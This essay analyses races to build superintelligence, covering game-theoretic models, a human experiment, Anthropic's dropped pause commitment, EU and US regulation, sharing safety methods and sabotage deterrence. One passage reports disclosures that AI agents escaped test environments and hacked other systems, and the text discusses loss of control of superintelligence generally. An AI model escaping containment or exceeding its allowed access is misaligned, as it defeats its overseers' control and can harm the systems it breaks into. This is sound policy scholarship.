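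A race could also increase the nuclear danger that the exit argument is meant to end. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and missiles, and autonomous weapons might disable the other's command posts. A government that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike has reason to keep it ready to launch faster, and AI-assisted decisions could leave less time to spot a false alarm. At the 0.5% a year that Macias assumed, the chance of nuclear war over ten years is about 5%. If a race raised the yearly risk to 2%, the ten-year chance would be about 18%. Nobody knows the true figures, but anyone making the exit argument has to count any nuclear risk that the race adds.

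### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

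A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. (The lead here is a gap in capability rather than in time.)

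1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be just below *s* − *D*.
2. If the follower overtakes, it gets almost *s* − *D*, the chance that its AI works.
3. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*.
4. Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants its safety level, *s*, to be as high as possible, since a disaster would ruin its victory. But if *s* exceeds *D*/*e*, the follower will overtake it. The leader therefore sets *s* to the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

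A leader with a lead of 0.4 can take 40% of full precautions without being overtaken, even if the follower takes none. At enmity 1 the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, while at enmity 0.5 its safety is 0.8 and the chance is 20%. In the second case the follower could still overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, and it gets 0.4 (half of 0.8) by letting the leader win.

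Armstrong and colleagues also average over possible leads, by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If that maximum is 1, the same as the cost of full precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
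| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team has more to gain from skimping on safety when it knows a rival is close behind than when it knows nothing. More teams also add danger in this version of the model, although they reduce it in some others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

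These percentages depend on strong assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, full precautions remove all risk, so two teams that cooperated could bring the risk to zero, and the race accounts for all of the danger. If the technical problem is hard, some danger would remain even without a race. Each team in the model also chooses its precautions only once and cannot decide to build nothing.

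Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster, so it never goes above 1 in the model and may be much lower in practice. A team that values winning at +1, losing at −1 and extinction at −10 has an enmity of about 0.18. At that level, the average risk of disaster for two teams that know each other's capability falls from 67% to about 17%. The danger a race adds therefore depends heavily on how much worse the racers consider extinction than defeat.

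The teams can also reduce their enmity. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If companies give away half, and value the causes that receive the money as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. In the example above, that cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. In the unpublished article *AI races*, Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. But the pledge and the lottery both require rivals to agree and keep their word, so neither offers much reassurance to someone who thinks rivals can't do that.

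### Carlsmith's example

In a 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, imagines two countries that can either race to build superintelligence or choose not to rush. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the world order that follows is somewhere between the one you would have led and the one your rival would have led. Carlsmith chose these numbers to show the structure of the choice, not as a forecast.

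He does not put values on the outcomes, but adding some makes the structure easier to see. In this example, extinction counts as 0, survival in a world led by your own country as 1, and survival in a world led by the rival as 0.5. The rival scores the outcomes the same way from its own side, and each country is equally likely to win if both rush. If neither rushes, each gets 90% of 0.75, or 0.675.

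| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675, 0.675 | 0.20, 0.50 |
| **You rush** | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too (0.675 against 0.50), and if it rushes, you do better by rushing (0.35 against 0.20). The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if you value a world led by the rival at less than about 0.11.

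In a stag hunt, expecting the other side to defect can make it defect. With the payoffs above, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same, and rush otherwise. Suppose both governments put that chance at 60%, so both plan to hold back. Officials in one country then announce that the other side will obviously cheat, so their own country has to go first. In response, the other government lowers its estimate to 30% and rushes. The officials seem to have been right, but each country's payoff has fallen from 0.675 to 0.35. Carlsmith concludes that credibly showing a willingness to hold back makes mutual restraint more likely.

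Holding back can even be the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose that when both countries rush, both finish, and either AI could independently cause extinction. The chance of survival is then 50% of 40%, or 20%. Against a rushing rival, rushing is worth only 0.15, while holding back is worth 0.20.

But Carlsmith warns that one of the countries may not believe in the danger. With the same values, a government that sees no risk of extinction expects an outcome worth 1 if it rushes alone, and 0.75 whether both rush or both hold back. It will therefore rush whatever the rival does, and it sees no benefit in an agreement. Better assurances from the rival would not change its mind, because the obstacle is what it believes about AI.

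Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk, and exactly one of them builds AGI whatever they choose. A country that holds back gives its rival a better chance of being first, and may still have to live with the more dangerous AGI that the faster pace produces. Countries tend to accelerate when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. They may accelerate even when the advantage does not outweigh the risks, although cooperation is then more stable.

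Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

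### When a state would choose to pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control would have to be before a state preferred to pause. Their model, from May 2026, has two states and four main quantities:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (losing the race safely is as good as winning it) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
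- the cost *C* of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the winner harder to predict.

A state that races improves its chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win later, and its AI is then completely safe. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

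| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, low uncertainty (0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, moderate uncertainty (0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, low uncertainty (0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even without an agreement. Many people would say that extinction is more than nine times as bad as victory is good, so the model makes a pause look quite achievable.

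An unequal race is harder to stop. If the frontrunner is ahead by 0.3 and the other values are those of the top row, it prefers to pause whenever the cost is positive, even if the laggard races. But the laggard races unless the cost is above about 3.9, because the frontrunner's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

The thresholds are low partly because Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the risk and still ends with superintelligence. Such a pause is closer to a successful delay than to a permanent ban. If a pause of the same length removed only part of the risk, the thresholds would be higher. The 15% is also an input, so the model cannot measure how much danger racing adds.

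Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their model. It treats each state as a single actor that chooses once between two options, and it assumes both states agree on the cost of losing control. Real governments face elections and internal rivals, and could keep developing AI while spending more on safety. They also act on how costly they think losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But a government can set up a safety institute and still care more about winning the race than about safety.

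### An experiment with people

All these models assume that the players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, reports an online experiment on how people actually choose. The analysis covered 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more.

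A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner then risked losing everything they had earned in the game, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it every time, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

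The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than players facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. When the race was level and the player's own last move had been safe, the odds were nearly twice as high.

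Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this result is fragile, since it was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice were slightly lower for those further behind.

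The game's rules could also explain this pattern, apart from any fear of falling behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which had AI language models play the same game, points out that a player who finishes behind never faces the risk of a setback. Unsafe development therefore carries no risk for a losing player unless they catch up. In a race to superintelligence, a loss of control would harm both sides, which is the main reason to hope they might hold back.

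A game like this can show that people answer a rival's risky move with one of their own, even when the risk to themselves is high and they don't especially like taking risks. That makes the spiral in Carlsmith's example more believable. The game cannot show how much racing adds to the danger, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. It also cannot show what states would do, because the players were strangers in a short game for small sums, whereas governments have advisers, spies and years to negotiate. Pham and colleagues found that the AI players were no better as stand-ins for states. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the game, and rewording it could change their choices.

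### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions that advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

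A race to build superintelligence could raise the risk of war. A superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten that power's survival, so China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it finished. They might not attack if they did not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, though Katzke and Futerman think the data centres would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but that would require a very close race with no time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a series of war games in which the side that had fallen behind regularly turned to military force.

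A decisive advantage also makes losing control of an AI worse, because an AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal danger to its own makers. They might also be more likely to lose control, since such an advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to adapt safety methods. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens and could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

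Katzke and Futerman model the race as a stag hunt because of these dangers. They illustrate the problem of trust with a country that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the country holds back. The country treats both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. If an agreement could reduce the chance of the rival building to below 10%, the country would be safer holding back.

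This argument's weak point is that it leaves out the reward for winning. If AI gives a state a decisive military advantage, losing control of it is more frightening, but being the only state to have it is also more valuable. Katzke and Futerman can largely ignore the reward because they assume that states want security, not dominance. Their stag hunt ranks mutual restraint above racing alone. Someone who wants to race and is confident of keeping control would reverse that order, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Showing that a race is dangerous does not settle which ranking is right. A state may also never face a clear choice about whether to race if superintelligence emerges gradually from AI that companies build to sell. That would also make restraint harder to verify.

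Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do consider the reward. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might give: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the 2 to 1 because of the dangers described above. They also lower the 4 to 3 because being first may not bring dominance. A rival could steal the AI or sabotage the project, or might be so close behind that the lead is worth little. This second change is hard to reconcile with Katzke and Futerman's argument, because rivals have less reason to go to war over being first if it does not bring dominance.

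With the new payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if the rival races. A state with any doubts about its rival would therefore still race. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on other benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research, and on the effect of one state's choice on the other's. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. Writing in 2025, they did not think a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. A state that raced because it thought a race was inevitable might therefore start one.

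## Can AI be made safe without an agreement between rivals?

Short of going to war, a state needs its rival's consent to limit the rival's missiles, but it can test its own AI systems, slow down its own companies and pay for safety research whatever the rival does. This is the most damaging reply to the consistency objection. If those measures are enough to make AI safe, premise 3 is false, and someone can consistently have no hope for treaties and still hope that AI can be made safe.

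Whether the reply works depends on what kind of good safety is. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen builds one stretch of the sea wall. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds the least. This makes protection from the sea a weakest-link good. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good, because one country that manages it protects all the others. Rivals can get a best-effort good without an agreement as long as one of them is able and willing to supply it, but they get a weakest-link good only if all of them do their part.

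### Spending a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get so far ahead of its rivals that it can make AI safe without a treaty. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a lead of only months in superintelligence could decide who dominates the world. Any party to a treaty would therefore have an enormous incentive to start a secret crash programme, and would fear that the others already had. If the United States were far enough ahead, it could use part of that lead to delay for perhaps six months at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are rapidly designing their successors, or it could move much of its computing power from capability to safety research. He thinks a two-year lead would leave enough time for this, while a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety.

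A developer that is ahead of its rivals can slow down and use its lead to do more safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". One cautious developer can do this without anyone else's agreement. But it gets only as much time as its lead allows, which may not be much if every developer is racing to build a lead to burn. As with any delay, it also helps only if the extra safety work can be done in that time.

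The leading country must also choose to use its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, but that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

Katzke and Futerman warned that rivals might attack first rather than wait while the leader takes its time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that this risk may rise even if AI could never shift the balance of power, as long as other states see American AI as a severe enough threat. They suggest that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Without such reassurance, a longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work but also gives rivals more reason to attack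 in the meantime.

### How long is the lead?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The exact gap is hard to estimate, partly because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released, but it looks much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to his two years.

A leader that pauses stands still while its rivals carry on. To see how quickly they would catch up, Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power has to make its algorithms ten times as efficient, which takes a little over three halvings. The same calculation gives these times:

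| Rival's computing power, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

The times in the table apply to a rival that starts with algorithms as good as the leader's and never gets more chips. A rival with worse algorithms would need longer, and one that keeps buying chips would need less time. Carlsmith adds that research might slow down during a pause, or speed up if AI systems do more of it.

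Chip controls work on the left-hand column by keeping the rival's share of computing power low. The United States has loosened them repeatedly, according to Rendall and colleagues, including by allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to be shipped to China under certain conditions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, which had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access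 entirely.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces the research a follower has to do but not the chips it needs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to the Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Sources disagree about how much it matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. A follower that depends on distillation can draw nearly level with a leader that has paused, but then has nothing stronger to copy. If the official is right, a pause might end the United States' lead without immediately putting China in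 front.

Theft would be worse, because a rival that stole the model would have no gap to close. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, cited a RAND report's judgment that security strong enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states was "currently not possible".

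America leads China by months, but no American company leads its American competitors by nearly as much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and on 17 November the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's new model roughly tied it. A company that paused alone could fall behind within weeks.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

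Anthropic once promised to pause even without an agreement with its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the company committed to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At first, the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

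On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Here a developer itself states the third premise of the consistency objection, although the policy adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

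In its announcement Anthropic described three other difficulties:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were out before they finished.
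- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a costly pause. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

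Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. It will delay if it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so with OpenAI about level, it currently requires very little of Anthropic. Anthropic will also delay if its competitors can all make a strong case that their own models are safe and it cannot match them. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit it to doing so.

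Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and some now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revised policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody would keep, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they added that a company that blames a collective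 action problem should be pushing harder for regulation.

The episode shows that a developer which had staked its reputation on safety was unwilling to make an unconditional promise to pause while competitors could continue. It does not prove that a company cannot pause alone, because one that preferred not to pause would give the same explanation.

### Laws that bind every developer in a country

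A national law could solve the part of Anthropic's problem that comes from American competitors. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Under the scheme he describes, each company would have to convince a regulator that its next step was safe before taking it, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The regulator could read a company's secret methods without passing them on, and the companies could keep competing. Governments already forbid some research, such as work on chemical weapons. A ban on unsafe AI would be harder to enforce, but a serious attempt would deter most developers.

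A law of this kind would also let a country use its lead over rivals to slow down. If American companies are weeks apart and China is months behind, no company can pause for long by itself, but a government that slowed all of them together could use the country's whole lead over China.

The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers apply to American companies because they sell in Europe. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.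 Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

This case also shows a weakness in the law. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests, according to the Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), yet a loss of control could happen inside a laboratory, before there is any product to keep off the market. The threat of losing European customers would also do little to deter a military project or a company with no customers in Europe.

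The United States has no comparable federal law. California and New York require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but this does not ensure the plans are adequate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward as of 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

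| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The last of these comes closest to a power to use up the lead. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The current lead may be gone by then.

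Even a strict American law would apply only within the United States. Carlsmith expects restraint to be harder internationally, where no one acts as regulator and some other country may be less restrained. Foreign competition also makes strict laws harder to pass. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Domestic law can therefore replace a race between many companies with a more manageable one between two or three countries.

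### Giving safety methods away

A state that wants its rival to be careful can help by sharing safety methods. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence, so anyone who finds a way to keep such systems under control has a reason to share it. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that hinders the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War because a rogue Soviet officer with a bomb would have endangered Americans too.

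Sharing safety methods has been described as the other side of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a risky step alone, so the least cautious one decides the outcome. But if one state solves the safety problem and publishes the answer, the others are likely to adopt it. On this view, the discovery of safety methods is a best-effort good. Carlsmith observes that a developer that drops out of the race can still contribute by putting more of its resources into safety research for others to use, although it would fall behind the most advanced systems.

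The comparison with nuclear locks is encouraging, but it makes sharing AI safety methods look easier than it is. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, so the United States gave up no military advantage by sharing the technology. Many methods that make an AI do what its developers want also make it more useful to them. Carlsmith warns that sharing safety research can leak valuable secrets, though he thinks this problem may be manageable. Nuclear engineers also knew how to build a lock, while nobody yet knows how to keep control of a superintelligence, so there may be no safety method ready to share when it is needed.

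The rival must also use the safety method it receives. It probably will if the method adds no expense or delay. If the method takes six months to apply and the rival fears losing the race, sharing it lets the rival make its AI safer but gives it no reason to accept the delay. A government that does not believe in the danger may not take even an easy precaution.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Fear of attack might restrain a rival that will not be careful on its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck any attempt. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that saw a rival getting close would begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb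 the data centres. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

Rival states can threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects without signing an agreement, and the threat is aimed at the least careful state. Carlsmith sees the approach's basis in existing rivalries as a serious advantage, but he thinks it looks "dangerously unstable" because it depends on states being unable to defend their projects against sabotage.

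Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how threatening to attack a rival's AI project could fail as a deterrent. AI may help developers find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and states' cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, well-aimed damage, even in wartime. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only missiles are left. A government might then fire on a data centre that it wrongly believes holds its rival's most advanced system, and the owner might have nuclear weapons. The threat also works only on a government that understands it. A state that regards its AI project as harmless will not expect an attack and so may continue with it.

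Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would carry out the threat, because it is hard to imagine one going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. This is a problem for deterrence, because the rival may not believe the threat until very late, when the other side is most likely to act on it.

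The arrangement would probably be temporary too. A nuclear arsenal is fairly easy to recognise, but the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI keeps falling, and once developers can do it without a huge data centre, an attacker has no obvious target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study, because a few years' delay would give safety researchers more time, and because an open race also carries a risk of nuclear war. They cannot say whether that risk is greater under deterrence or in an open race.

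Deterrence by sabotage is a poor fallback for the technological-exit argument. While it works, nobody builds the superintelligence that is supposed to end the nuclear danger. People who expect nuclear deterrence to fail sooner or later would also have to trust a newer kind of deterrence, with less warning and vaguer limits.

### Which kind of good is AI safety?

The least careful developer can account for most of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, each could lose control independently of the others, and one loss of control is enough for a catastrophe. Four are careful and each have a 1% chance of losing control, while the fifth has a 30% chance.

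| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One careful developer removes its risk completely | 32% |
| The careless developer becomes as careful as the rest | 5% |
| All five adopt a method that halves the risk | 17% |

Even perfect care by one developer achieves almost nothing if a rival is careless. One developer's safety discovery can achieve a lot, but only if the careless rival adopts it too. Knowing how to make AI safe is therefore a best-effort good, which depends on the most successful developer, while using that knowledge is a weakest-link good, which depends on the least careful one.

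The least careful developer would matter less if the first superintelligence could protect everyone from later ones, for example if the winner imposed limits on all the other developers. Safety would then depend on whoever finished first, which is not much more reassuring, because a developer can often finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

Even without a treaty, a developer has a selfish reason to be careful, because it is likely to be among the victims if it loses control of a superintelligence. The sea wall comparison is also too gloomy in this respect, since a lazy builder on Hirshleifer's island may hope that the storm will strike somewhere else. The strength of the developer's reason depends on what it believes about the danger and how badly it wants to win.

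Only a few companies and states can now afford to develop the most advanced AI, which limits the number of possible weak links. Rendall and colleagues expect this to change in the long run, as better algorithms let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably nowhere near success, but an approach that depends on every serious developer being careful becomes harder to sustain as more of them appear.

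Premise 3 is too strong if it means that only an agreement can make AI safer. A lead can give the leader extra months to work on safety, a law can stop companies in one country from undercutting each other, and a published safety method can help even an enemy. But if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, these measures leave the main danger in place whenever that developer is in a rival state. To answer the objection with these measures, a defender of the exit argument has to believe either that the rival will be careful for its own reasons, or that the leader can solve the safety problem and then protect everyone else within those few months.

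## Do the obstacles to arms control also block agreement on AI safety?

Premise 4 of the consistency objection is that whatever blocks agreement on weapons also blocks agreement on AI. The usual explanation for failed arms control is fear of cheating, and rival AI powers would fear that too. But a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting inspectors in, so political scientists have asked why states so often refuse and what else stops them from agreeing. Some of their answers apply to AI much better than others.

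### Inspections that expose secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control is rare because inspectors learn too much. A visit to check that a military base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. As a state opens up more, its rival can be surer that it isn't cheating, but also learns more that would be useful in a war.

An agreement therefore needs a minimum level of monitoring, enough to probably catch cheating. It also needs a maximum, because a state that learns too much from monitoring would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can agree on inspections only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. The minimum rises when cheating is quick or brings a large gain, and the maximum falls when the inspected site holds other secrets. If spies and satellites already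 provide the minimum, the states need no inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors for about a decade, because a battleship takes years to build and is very hard to hide.

Iraq is their example of a severe conflict between the two conditions. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

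The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can help. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. In the second round of talks they proposed continuous checks at a single Soviet missile plant, using a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the arrangement was good enough.

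AI secrets are unusually easy to steal. A spy can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto a portable drive, and can memorise a clever algorithm. An inspector enforcing a safety standard may need to examine the model itself, its safeguards and its defences against theft. Verifying a halt can require less access, because an inspector can confirm that the chips are switched off while learning almost nothing else, but everyone then loses the use of AI. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check but might have done too much economic damage.

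Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a state if civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on much of what goes on. These conditions fit American data centres better than Chinese ones. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe growing partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies. If more military work runs on the same systems as civilian work, a visiting inspector might learn more about it.

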